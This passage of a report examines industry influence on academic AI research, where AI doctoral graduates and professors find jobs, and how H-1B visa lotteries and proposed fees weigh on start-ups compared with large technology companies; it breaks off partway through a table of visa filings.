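Those six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone had authors on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft had authors on five. Some of the fall could therefore reflect an increase in joint papers. The 2024 papers have also had less time to be cited, so the list may change.

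Academics still seem to rely on companies' models and ideas but know less about how the models work, which suggests that companies have published less rather than lost influence. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, while universities on their own produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the code used to train them.

Earlier data also point to less publishing by companies. In Houssard's sample, 23.2% of academic papers later appeared in a journal or conference, compared with 14.3% of papers from mixed teams and 4.7% from companies alone. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the company-funded share of conference papers fell after 2020, while those papers' share of citations grew relative to their number. They note that Meta released its LLaMA report as a preprint and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. Citation databases can easily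 miss a report that appears only on a company's website.

Publishing less may even give companies more influence over some research topics. When Google published the design of a new kind of model, anyone could examine it and propose an alternative. But academics who can only send questions to a finished model tend to study its answers, and they depend on the developer to keep it available.

### Telling selection from influence

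Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing research with and without company involvement, so selection effects could explain some or all of the differences. Yue (2023) reduces the problem by studying AI researchers who hold both university and company posts and accounting for their quality. This is better than comparing all company authors with all academics, but a professor who accepts a company post may already have been planning to change direction. The same doubt applies to the finding in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that academics' work tends to become less novel after they move to industry.

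Companies can change what a field studies without changing any individual's research, by funding scientists whose views and methods already suit them and otherwise leaving them alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. In a hypothetical field, 50 laboratories study large language models and 50 study other approaches, and every professor studies what he or she wants. Companies fund 20 of the language-model laboratories, and over ten years each of the 20 trains three extra students who start similar laboratories. The field then has 110 language-model laboratories and 50 others, so the language-model share has risen from 50% to 69%.

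A lottery could separate these effects. Suppose that 600 professors apply to a programme, and chance decides which of three offers each one gets: a grant whose topic a company must approve, a grant of the same size with no such condition, or nothing. Independent readers who don't know who received what then sort each professor's papers by topic for three years before and after. These invented results show how to read the outcome:

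| Offer | Papers on language models, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant with company approval | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Grant without conditions | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| No grant | 40% | 55% | +15 points |

The professors without a grant moved 15 points towards language models, along with the rest of the field. Money alone added 5 points, perhaps because it let professors afford the computing. The company's right to approve the topic added another 10. Simply comparing company-funded professors with unfunded ones would have combined the last two effects and included any difference that existed before the grants.

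The trial's 400 grants would cost $120 million at $300,000 each, the top of the range that MIT and IBM now offer. That is slightly more than Amazon put into Build on Trainium. Even with 400 grants, the trial would be barely large enough. If it records only whether each professor works on language models, chance alone can easily produce a ten-percentage-point difference in the share who do between two groups of 200.

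Using existing records would be cheaper. The MIT-IBM lab turned down more than 200 proposals in its first four years, and researchers could compare the professors who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one. If 30 professors on each side were close enough to the cutoff, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 25 percentage points, so several laboratories would have to pool their records. They would also have to share the scores of rejected proposals, which companies and universities normally keep private.

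Neither design measures anticipation, because everyone who applied may already have chosen a topic to please the company. Researchers could study it when a company announces a programme without warning and only some universities can apply. If professors at eligible universities change their topics before any money arrives, and similar professors elsewhere don't, the prospect of funding is the likely reason. Industrial selection would take longest to measure, because it works through students, and researchers would have to follow them until they ran their own laboratories.

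## Where AI doctoral graduates and professors go

Companies influence university research by hiring researchers as well as by funding them. A new PhD who joins Google does not run a university laboratory that trains others, but may later leave to start a rival company. Where researchers work therefore affects both what universities study and how many AI developers compete.

### From admission to a first job

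A doctorate in computer science at an American university usually takes five or six years. A department admits the student, and a professor often covers the costs from research grants, some of which come from companies. Companies also pay for fellowships and hire students as summer interns, whose work they can see before making a job offer. They meet other students at conferences. Semafor's *NeurIPS the hottest event for recruiting AI talent* describes large booths where trading firms such as Citadel competed with technology companies for AI researchers. Some students there saw a year or two in Silicon Valley as an alternative to a postdoctoral fellowship.

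In 2023 international students made up 79.7% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at US universities (90,570 of 113,633), according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026). Most of these students were probably taking master's degrees, so the doctoral share is a better guide to who might become a researcher. By Stanford HAI's count, 55% of people who completed doctorates in AI software fields in 2024 were not US residents, compared with 67% at master's level. Most of these graduates need a visa to stay, which restricts their choice of employer.

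### More graduates, the same number of company jobs

Stanford HAI also reports the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, using a yearly survey of university computing departments.

| First job | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 | Change, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 | 280 | 288 | +8 |
| Academia | 72 | 79 | 145 | +66 |
| Government | 6 | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| Total | 154 | 362 | 442 | +80 |
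| Industry's share | 49% | 77% | 65% | −12 points |

Industry's share of AI doctoral graduates has fallen from 77.3% to 65% since 2022, although the AI Index describes it as flat. The number entering industry stayed nearly flat, rising by eight while the total grew by 22%. If that number hadn't changed at all, industry's share would have fallen to 77.3 ÷ 1.22, or about 63%. Academia took 66 of the 80 extra graduates, so the statement that all the growth went to academia is nearly right.

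Elsewhere the same chapter gives industry's 2024 share as 62.75% and academia's as 31.59%, based on about 459 graduates, including some who were unemployed, self-employed or in other situations. The 2022 figure of 77% excludes these groups, so comparing it with 62.75% exaggerates the fall in industry's share.

Stanford HAI argues that these figures are evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. They show that companies were not hiring a growing share of new graduates. But many first jobs in academia are postdoctoral posts that last a year or two, so some of the 145 may have joined a company since.

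Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, partly avoid this problem by looking at people three years after their degree. They matched about 150,000 computer science conference authors with online job profiles. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 39% were working in industry three years later, including 5% at one of six large companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 53% and 11%. The six companies' share of the PhDs in industry therefore rose from about 13% to 21%. Over the same period, the share of PhDs in tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%.

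### How much one accepted paper matters

Large companies might hire people who would have done well anywhere. To separate a paper's effect on a career from its author's ability, Miserocchi and colleagues used decisions at ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews and rejected submissions. They studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020.

Reviewers agree on the best and worst papers, but decisions on those in the middle depend partly on luck. When NeurIPS tested its review process in 2014, a second review rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted authors in their ratings, education and careers, then compared the two groups before and after the decision.

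Among people not already at one of the six companies, acceptance raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the gain reached 9.4 points after three years. The gain went mainly to men, while for women acceptance raised the chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 points within two years. The accepted papers still had slightly higher average ratings after the weighting, so better work may explain part of these effects.

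Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor the ICLR conference, and often hold recruiting events there. Students and postdoctoral researchers with accepted papers were about one percentage point more likely to join one of that year's smaller sponsors within a year. They were no more likely to join companies that had sponsored the conference only in other years, which suggests that meeting researchers in person helps sponsors recruit them a little. The six large companies sponsor almost every year, so the same test can't measure how much their booths help them recruit.

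Any employer can read the list of accepted papers. If the six companies gain most from it, they probably have more to offer the authors or more jobs to fill.

### Research after leaving a university

The best data on older researchers come from tax and employment records. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked scientific papers to US Census Bureau data on 42,000 AI researchers. Industry employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The share of academic researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. The study includes doctoral students on university payrolls, so the rate for professors alone is probably lower.

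The share of researchers under 40 who moved to a large, established company each year rose from about 2.6% in 2017 to 3.8% by 2021, while the share who moved to other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues count a company as established only if it is at least 20 years old and has at least 1,000 employees. Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may come from moves to Google being counted in this category for the first time.

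Researchers who leave universities for industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with researchers who moved between universities, since people who change jobs may differ from those who stay. Three years after the move, the researchers in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers relative to the comparison group. Their patents rose by 530%, but from such a low base that the chance of patenting anything in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall in papers, 57% after five years, when they compared people who joined the six large companies with people who took tenure-track posts. They roughly estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year. That may be too high if researchers publish more than usual just before a move in order to attract offers.

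*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* also reports that the longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited and disruptive their papers became. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the older work it was based on. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* that the study covers 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers between 2000 and 2021.

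Companies tend to hire researchers whose work has been unusually successful. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), an earlier study of 60,701 researchers, the 8% who moved from academia to industry had the most publications and the highest average citations. Some decline after hiring is likely, because a researcher who has just written an exceptional paper will probably write a less successful one next, wherever they work.

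Moves between universities suggest how large this effect is. Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, followed 11,535 American professors who changed universities. After allowing for each professor's earlier trend, they found that output stayed within about 5% of the expected level, but citation impact was about 11% lower four years after the move. A modest fall in citations therefore needn't be an effect of industry, but a 57% or 65% fall in papers is far too large for a change of employer alone to explain.

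Other studies also disagree about quality. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies became less likely to publish anything that others cited, but more likely to produce a very highly cited AI paper. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) reports that academic teams produce more novel work, while teams with industry authors produce more disruptive work. The findings are compatible if companies publish few papers, some of them very influential, and the typical recruit publishes little of note.

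### Students whose professors leave

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tested whether AI professors' departures from universities affect the companies their students start. They identified 211 AI professors at North American universities who left fully or partly between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs at companies and 62 to found start-ups. One left in 2004 and 40 left in 2018. They also found 504 AI entrepreneurs among people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018.

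Gofman and Jin measured departures as a share of each university's AI professors. A one-standard-deviation rise in tenured professors' departures on this measure, four to six years before a class graduated, was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders in that class. Such a rise at every university would have meant about 25 fewer founders over nine years. The graduates' start-ups also raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less each. Gofman and Jin think the students missed advanced training, since the effect was strongest for people with master's degrees or doctorates and for departures of professors who specialised in deep learning.

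Companies don't pick professors at random, and a university in decline might lose both its professors and its most promising students. Gofman and Jin therefore compared each university with itself over time and allowed for trends that affected all of them. They found that departures of AI professors had no effect on graduates' other software and internet start-ups, so a general decline of the university is an unlikely cause. Local economic trouble is also unlikely, because 87% of the founders set up their companies in a different city from their university.

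A decline in the university's AI group could still produce the same pattern on its own. The timing is also a little odd, because departures one to three years before graduation had no measurable effect, although some of those professors must have left before two-year master's students arrived. Gofman and Jin used nine measures of departures, so one or two could show an effect by chance.

Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about frontier developers, because most of the 432 start-ups applied AI to fields such as retail and cybersecurity. Departing professors also founded their own start-ups, which raised $23 million on average within two years.

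### Pay, computing and freedom to publish

In Akcigit and colleagues' data, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001, while the top 1% in universities earned $392,000, up from $301,000. These figures are adjusted for inflation but exclude gains on shares and unused stock options. More typical researchers who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more, relative to their earlier pay, than those who moved between universities. For scientists in general, the premium was 23%. A few offers are far larger. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Why sky-high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future*, a comment in *Nature*.

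The effect of computing is harder to isolate because the companies with the most computers also pay the most. Top pay began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, when neural networks trained on graphics processors began to win image-recognition contests. Younger researchers shifted to large companies after 2017, when Google published the transformer, a model design that improves with more data and computing. Akcigit and colleagues think large companies were best placed to use it, which fits the timing. But banks such as JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley also hired AI professors in Gofman and Jin's sample, so good pay can be enough to attract them without a frontier computing cluster.

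Freedom to publish is a reason to stay at a university. Researchers who moved to industry became 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper in a given year. People who care most about publishing should be the least willing to leave, so some of this drop may reflect who accepts company jobs, even in a comparison limited to people who changed jobs. Growing secrecy at companies might help explain why more new PhDs chose academia after 2022, but so might a lack of company openings.

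Some professors hold a university job and a company job at the same time. About 11.5% of academic AI researchers had more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% before. Professors interviewed for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether joint posts had since become rarer. One, Bari of New York University, thought they had, because companies were offering professors millions of dollars to work full-time.

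### Who supplies the frontier labs

None of these studies tracks OpenAI or Anthropic separately. Gofman and Jin's list of departures is the closest guide, though it stops in 2018. By then, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had hired 22 professors, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12, together a third of the professors who took company jobs. Carnegie Mellon lost the most professors (16, all tenured), followed by the University of Washington and Berkeley.

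Many researchers work at a larger company before joining one of the newer labs. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at Toronto, sold a start-up to Google in 2013 and moved there with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever then went to OpenAI, which paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016, and later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Famous careers like his may not be typical, but they show that a large company's recruits can later build its competitors.

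AI specialists are spread much more evenly across the universities that train them than across the companies that hire them. The four universities that awarded the most doctorates in AI software fields in 2024 were Georgia Tech, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois. Together they awarded 565 of about 6,000, or roughly 9%. That count covers a broad range of subjects and does not separate out the few graduates whom frontier labs compete for, who could come from a smaller group of departments.

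Large companies may also hire researchers partly to keep them from rivals, as Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue in a working paper. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch ’Em All* describes the paper sceptically, quoting the economist Ronald Coase's complaint that economists look for a monopoly explanation whenever they don't understand a business practice. A fall in published papers can't show whether companies are hoarding researchers, because those doing secret work publish as little as those with nothing to do. Hoarding would also be expensive, since companies would have to compete with investors who have repeatedly paid senior researchers to leave and start new labs.

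Some founders of AI companies came from abroad and attended American graduate schools. In 2023 the National Foundation for American Policy found that 28 of 43 leading American AI companies had at least one immigrant founder, and 18 had a founder who first came to the United States as an international student.

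## How H-1B sponsorship works and what it costs an employer

A foreign student who finishes a computer science doctorate at Berkeley may have job offers from Google and from a three-person start-up. Either can employ her for up to three years without sponsoring a visa. To keep her longer, the company will usually need to sponsor her for an H-1B, which most employers can get only through an annual lottery.

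### Working after graduation

Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign students work in jobs directly related to their degree. A school official recommends the student, who then applies to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that also decides H-1B petitions. OPT lasts up to 12 months, and graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can add another 24, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026).

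Three years of OPT usually cover three H-1B lotteries. In 2025, the last year in which everyone had the same odds, USCIS selected 118,660 of 336,153 people, or 35.3%, according to Fragomen's *USCIS Releases Selection Numbers for the FY 2026 H-1B Cap* (2025). At those odds, someone who enters three lotteries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.647³) of being selected at least once. Google can easily employ someone for three years while it keeps trying, but a start-up with enough cash for 18 months gets one or two tries before it must raise more money.

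If every try fails, a company with offices abroad can still keep her. Britta Glennon, who studies immigration at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made this point to Osmonbekov (2026) in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H-1B visas*. Amazon and Microsoft can place workers in Canada, India or China, and large companies may open offices in Vancouver or Toronto partly for this reason. A start-up can let an engineer work remotely from abroad, but that is a bigger sacrifice for a team of three than for a company with thousands of staff.

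OPT is also cheap for employers, but it may become more expensive. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, proposed to charge universities $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one. Under DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), three years of work for a science graduate would therefore cost at least $100,000. Universities could pass the cost on to students or employers, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Certified Schools’ First OPT Recommendations* (2026).

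DHS has proposed a fee on Optional Practical Training (OPT) to discourage fraud, including schemes in which people pay a school mainly to stay in the country. The US Chamber of Commerce agrees that fraud is a problem, but Shen (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, objects that DHS based the amount on H-1B fees rather than on what OPT costs to run. If DHS adopts the proposal, start-ups will lose their cheapest way to employ foreign graduates.

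### Registration and the weighted lottery

In March the employer registers each candidate online and pays $215, up from $10 in earlier years. USCIS used to enter each registration in the lottery separately, so a person registered by five companies had five chances. In the 2023 lottery, people with more than one registration accounted for 408,891 of the 758,994 eligible registrations, according to WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*. USCIS now selects people instead of registrations, and by 2025 the number of registrations for people with more than one had fallen to 7,828.

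The March 2026 lottery, for jobs starting in fiscal year 2027, was the first to favour higher pay. The Department of Labor sets four wage levels for each occupation in each area, from Level I for beginners to Level IV for the most experienced. A candidate gets one entry at Level I, two at Level II, three at Level III and four at Level IV, as National Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026) explains.

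Four entries don't give four times the chance, because a person can win only once. If each entry has a chance p of coming up, someone with n entries wins with a probability of about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Two invented lotteries show what this means:

| Wage level | Entries | Crowded lottery (p = 10%) | Less crowded lottery (p = 35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 10% | 35% |
| II | 2 | 19% | 58% |
| III | 3 | 27% | 73% |
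| IV | 4 | 34% | 82% |

A Level IV candidate is 3.4 times as likely to win as a Level I candidate in the crowded lottery, but only 2.3 times as likely in the less crowded one. The formula also covers repeated entries, so if p stays at 35%, a Level I candidate who enters three lotteries has the same 73% chance of winning as a Level III candidate who enters one. A start-up that cannot wait three years can raise its candidate's chance in a single lottery by paying a higher salary, if it has the money.

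USCIS released the first results in a post on X in May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Eligible registrations had fallen by 38.5%, from 343,981 to 211,600. The immigration lawyer Wolfsdorf (2026) reports in *H-1B Cap Reached* that only 17.7% of the selected registrations were at Level I, and that 71.5% of those selected had advanced degrees from American universities, up from 57% a year earlier. If USCIS selected about as many people as in 2025, it chose roughly 56% of the candidates, so the less crowded lottery in the table is probably closer to what happened.

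The 17.7% figure doesn't show how much the new system hurt beginners, because USCIS had not published selection rates by wage level when National Law Review wrote about the lottery at the end of July. Registrations may have fallen because employers gave up on candidates with only one entry, but a new $100,000 fee was also discouraging employers from recruiting abroad.

Wage levels measure pay relative to the same occupation in the same area, so a Level IV worker isn't necessarily well paid. A salary that puts a software developer at Level IV in a small city may only reach Level I or II in San Francisco. A company with offices in several cities can sometimes improve a candidate's odds by offering the job in a city where the occupation pays less, if she will actually work there. Most start-ups have only one office, and they often pay partly in shares, which generally don't count towards the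 wage level.

OpenAI or a new lab that has just raised $1 billion can offer an experienced researcher a Level IV salary almost anywhere, but a start-up with little more than Y Combinator's $500,000 usually cannot. The weighted lottery therefore favours funding more than size, and venture capitalists decide which young companies are well funded.

### From petition to green card

Before petitioning for the worker, the employer files a labor condition application (LCA) with the Department of Labor, promising to pay at least the going wage for the job in that area and no less than it pays similar employees. One LCA can cover several positions, some of which the employer may never fill, so LCA counts overstate how many foreign workers arrive.

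The employer then sends USCIS a petition, with evidence that the job requires a degree in a specific subject and that the candidate has one. In 2026, employers had 90 days from 1 April to file, and workers could start on 1 October at the earliest, according to *USCIS Completes Fiscal Year 2027 H-1B Lottery* (National Law Review, 2026). Before the recent six-figure fees, an H-1B usually cost $2,000 to $5,000, according to *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas* (Stan, 2026). Large companies have lawyers who file hundreds of these petitions a year, while a start-up founder has to pay an outside lawyer and learn the process for one hire.

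The timetable can matter more than the paperwork. A start-up that finds the right engineer in London in April 2026 must wait for the March 2027 lottery and can't bring her to California until October 2027 at the earliest. A seed-stage company may have run out of money by then, whereas Google can employ her in London in the meantime.

Once a worker has won the lottery, other companies can hire her without entering it again. The new employer files its own petition, and she can usually start work as soon as USCIS receives it. This helps start-ups, because they can recruit someone whom a large company has already taken through the lottery. But she takes a risk by moving, because if the start-up fails, she normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change to a different status or leave the country.

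H-1B status normally lasts up to six years, so a worker who wants to stay longer needs permanent residence (a green card). In the usual process, the employer first advertises the job and shows the Department of Labor that no qualified American is available. It then petitions USCIS, which checks that the employer can pay the salary. A start-up without revenue has a harder time proving this than Google does.

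The worker then waits for a green card. Because the law limits how many people from one country can receive green cards each year, Indian citizens can wait more than a decade. They can extend their H-1B status during the wait, but if they change employers early in the process, the new company often has to repeat the employer's part of it. A large company can begin the process soon after hiring someone, which gives that person a good reason to stay.

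### The $100,000 fee in the courts

On 19 September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employers paid $100,000. He presented the payment as a way to stop employers from using foreign workers to hold down wages while still letting companies hire the best people. The payment requirement first seemed to cover all new petitions. A month later USCIS explained that it covered only workers outside the United States, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*.

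A graduate who changed from a student visa to an H-1B inside the country therefore didn't trigger the fee, unless USCIS found her ineligible for the change, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. Start-ups could keep hiring from American universities, but recruiting from Toronto or London became very expensive. Start-up and venture capital groups asked the White House to exempt young technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Startups Seek Solutions to Avoid Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2025). DHS had indicated it would consider exemptions only case by case.

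Judges have disagreed about whether the president can charge the fee. On 23 December 2025 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., rejected a challenge by the Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities, holding that the fee fell within the president's broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin of Massachusetts ruled for a group of 20 states, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports. He found that the fee was a tax the president had no authority to impose.

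USCIS could charge the fee again from 12 June while an appeals court considered whether to suspend Sorokin's order. The court declined on 24 July, and USCIS had to stop charging it, according to the University of Michigan International Center (2026). On 28 July USCIS confirmed that it would not collect the fee for now, but said DHS still intended to collect it if the order was lifted, as Visaserve's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again* reports.

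The original proclamation was due to expire in September 2026, but on 18 September Trump extended the fee for another year. On 30 September a federal judge in California ruled that the agencies had not followed the procedure the law requires for new rules. AIP describes the order as a preliminary injunction, while Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that the judge struck down the policies that put the fee into effect. Either way, employers don't have to pay the fee for now. According to AIP's guide, last updated on 23 November, DHS has suspended it while the litigation continues.

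### A second fee for everyone under the cap

In August 2026 DHS proposed another fee, which doesn't depend on the president's power over entry. Under DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), an employer would pay $103,265 with every petition that counts towards the annual limit of 85,000. To set the fee, DHS estimated that $8,777,488,035 of the government's yearly immigration costs needed funding, divided this by 85,000 and rounded to the nearest five dollars.

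The new fee would matter much more to start-ups because it would also cover graduates already in the United States. The proposal covers all petitions under the limit, although Stan reports that it would spare people on student visas. *$103,265 Fee Planned for All Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (Cardman, 2026) confirms that the fee would apply even if the worker changes status inside the country. Universities would not pay, and neither would companies that extend a worker's H-1B or hire her from another H-1B employer, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

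DHS argues that employers can afford the fee. The median H-1B worker earned $133,000 in fiscal 2025, which comes to $798,000 over six years, and the fee is about 13% of that total. But the employer would pay the whole fee at the start, when it equals 78% of the first year's salary, and would get nothing back if the worker left after a year. The worker's next employer would pay no fee, so a start-up could save money by hiring people whose first employers had already paid, if it could persuade them to leave. It could also pay the fee for someone who then left for a company like Google.

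Osmonbekov reports that DHS estimates the fee would have a significant economic impact on 11,051 small organisations, 76% of those it analysed. Glennon expects companies to stop sponsoring beginners and the visas to go increasingly to senior staff at large companies. DHS thinks employers could still use all 85,000 visas. If they don't, the fee will raise less than DHS needs, because its calculation is based on 85,000 payments.

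The law lets DHS set fees that recover the full cost of immigration services. It is less clear whether DHS can make one group of applicants cover so much of the system's cost. DHS acknowledges that it has never directly moved costs from one programme to another on the grounds that the second programme's applicants could better afford them. AIP expects lawsuits. The immigration lawyer Elizabeth Ricci told Osmonbekov that this fee has a better chance in court than the first because DHS is following the normal rule-making process. According to Stan, who cites Reuters, the administration could finish that process by the end of 2026, in time for petitions in 2027.

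### Ten hires

A start-up with a $3 million seed round and a company with a $30 billion round, the amount Anthropic raised in the first quarter of 2026, would pay the same for ten hires:

| Cost of ten H-1B petitions | Total | Share of $3 million | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary costs, at $5,000 each | $50,000 | 1.7% | 0.0002% |
| The $100,000 fee, for workers abroad | $1,000,000 | 33% | 0.003% |
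| The proposed $103,265 fee | $1,032,650 | 34% | 0.003% |
| Both fees, for workers abroad | $2,032,650 | 68% | 0.007% |

The last row is possible because DHS would charge the proposed fee on top of the first fee if the courts revived the first one. Ten people at the median H-1B salary cost $1.33 million a year, so $3 million would pay them for about 27 months if the start-up had no other expenses. The proposed fee alone would cut that to about 18 months.

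One petition, at about $103,000, would take 3.4% of a $3 million round. A founder might accept that for an exceptional researcher, but few companies with $3 million would sponsor ten people. For a company with only Y Combinator's $500,000, one petition would take 21%. A frontier developer could sponsor 1,000 people for about $103 million, or 0.3% of a $30 billion round. The fee would do little to limit hiring at frontier developers and would do the most harm to companies too young to have raised much money.

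### Visas without a lottery

Established researchers can often get an O-1, a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability, instead of an H-1B. The O-1 has no annual limit, and an employer can apply at any time. A scientist usually qualifies by meeting at least three of eight criteria, such as important original research, published articles, prizes, reviewing other people's work and high pay. A researcher with several well-cited papers at leading AI conferences has a good chance of qualifying, but a talented engineer who has spent five years writing unpublished code at a company has less evidence to submit.

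The L-1 moves an employee from a company's foreign office to its American one. She must have worked abroad for the company for at least a year and be a manager or have specialised knowledge of its business. Google can use it to bring a researcher from DeepMind in London to California. It can also send someone who has lost the H-1B lottery abroad and bring her back later. Most start-ups have no foreign office, and an L-1 worker cannot simply join a start-up, because the visa covers only work for the same corporate group.

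The EB-1 is a green card for, among others, people of extraordinary ability and outstanding researchers. People of extraordinary ability can apply for themselves, without a job offer, and once they have the green card they can work anywhere or start a company. This makes the EB-1 especially useful to founders and senior scientists, though Indian and Chinese citizens can face a long wait. The EB-2 national interest waiver also lets people apply for themselves if they can show that their work benefits the country.

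Government statistics don't separate frontier AI researchers from other visa holders, so each visa's requirements are the best guide to who uses it. The requirements suggest well-known scientists have several options wherever they work, while less established people depend more on the H-1B. A start-up may therefore find it easier to sponsor a famous researcher than the young engineers on her team. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, recommends considering the O-1 and L-1 for candidates abroad, but only companies with foreign offices can use the L-1.

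### Founders on the university payroll

Universities are exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas, so they can sponsor workers at any time of year, without a lottery. Some university incubators use this exemption to help foreign founders. The university gives the founder a part-time job, such as mentoring students, and petitions for her. Her start-up then files a second petition, which is also exempt, but only as long as she keeps the university job. Wolfsdorf suggests that many other employers could make similar arrangements with universities.

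The University of Massachusetts Boston has sponsored founders for H-1B visas since 2014 under the Global Entrepreneur in Residence programme, which the state helped to set up. Founders work part-time for the university and spend the rest of their time on their companies. If a founder owns more than half of her start-up, USCIS approves the start-up's first petition for her and the first extension for no more than 18 months each.

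Such a job can cost much less than the proposed fee of $103,265. In a hypothetical case, a university that employed a founder for ten hours a week at $50 an hour would pay her $26,000 a year, so the same money would buy almost four years of her work. The older $100,000 fee is a bigger threat to these programmes because it applied to universities as well. If the courts revive it, a university will have to pay it to bring in a founder from abroad, but not to sponsor one who is already in the country as a student.

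The exemption can also help large companies. A company can sponsor an employee outside the limit if she spends at least half her time at a university on work that supports the university's research or teaching. Joint laboratories such as the one MIT runs with IBM could provide such work. A professor with an exempt H-1B can also take a second job at a company while she keeps her university post.

A university job can solve a foreign founder's visa problem early enough for her to raise venture capital. She can then use the money to pay for computing and staff, but her exemption from the H-1B lottery doesn't cover the people she hires. An engineer who needs a first H-1B must enter the lottery, qualify for another visa or find a university job of his own.

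## Whether sponsorship draws AI talent to the largest employers

Relative to its size, a start-up spends more money and time, and takes on more risk, to sponsor a foreign worker than a large company does. If that affects where people work, foreign specialists should join large companies more often than Americans with the same training do. This can't be tested with visa records, because they cover only people who needed a visa. Surveys of graduates are better evidence, and the visa lottery is also useful because it decides by chance which employers get the people they want.

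### Who gets the visas

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, USCIS approved 4,644 petitions from Amazon for initial H-1B employment, 1,555 from Meta, 1,394 from Microsoft and 1,050 from Google. The National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates in FY 2025* (2025) reports that this was the first year these four companies held the top four places. But their 8,643 approvals were only 7.5% of the 114,806 granted to all employers. (The total exceeds the annual limit of 85,000 because it includes petitions from universities and petitions for people taking a second H-1B job.) The next-largest employer had 0.7%, so the HHI, a measure of concentration, cannot be above 90 for new H-1B approvals, compared with about 1,800 for venture funding in the first quarter of 2026.

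More than half of the approvals went to employers that had 15 or fewer, and 61% of the 28,277 employers had just one. Employers with few approvals aren't necessarily small, though. A supermarket chain that sponsors one data scientist has as many approvals as a three-person start-up that sponsors its first engineer. The count also lists some related companies separately. ByteDance had 449 approvals and TikTok, which it founded, had 412. Together they would have ranked fifth.

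The four companies reached the top partly because approvals fell at Indian outsourcing companies, which do computing work for American clients. The seven largest of these had 4,573 approvals in 2025, 70% fewer than in 2015. Approvals at the four American companies rose by about a fifth in a year, with nearly all of the increase at Amazon and Meta. Their lead may not last. Bickerton (2026) reports in *H-1B Approvals Surge Eightfold at Major Texas Tech Employer* that Infosys, one of the Indian companies, went from 257 new approvals in fiscal 2025 to 2,088 in fiscal 2026, a total that would have ranked second in 2025.

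Researchers use labor condition applications, in which employers name the occupation, to see what the workers do. The National Foundation for American Policy classes more than 80% of the applications for new jobs at Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as connected to AI. But 60% were for software developers, who might work on advertising, online shopping or payroll. Only 6% were for computer and information research scientists, the category closest to AI research.

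The table compares nine months of these applications with a full year of approvals. The totals in the second column are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Company | Certified applications for new jobs, October 2024 to June 2025 | Of these, research scientists | Approvals for initial employment, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4,730 | 325 | 4,644 |
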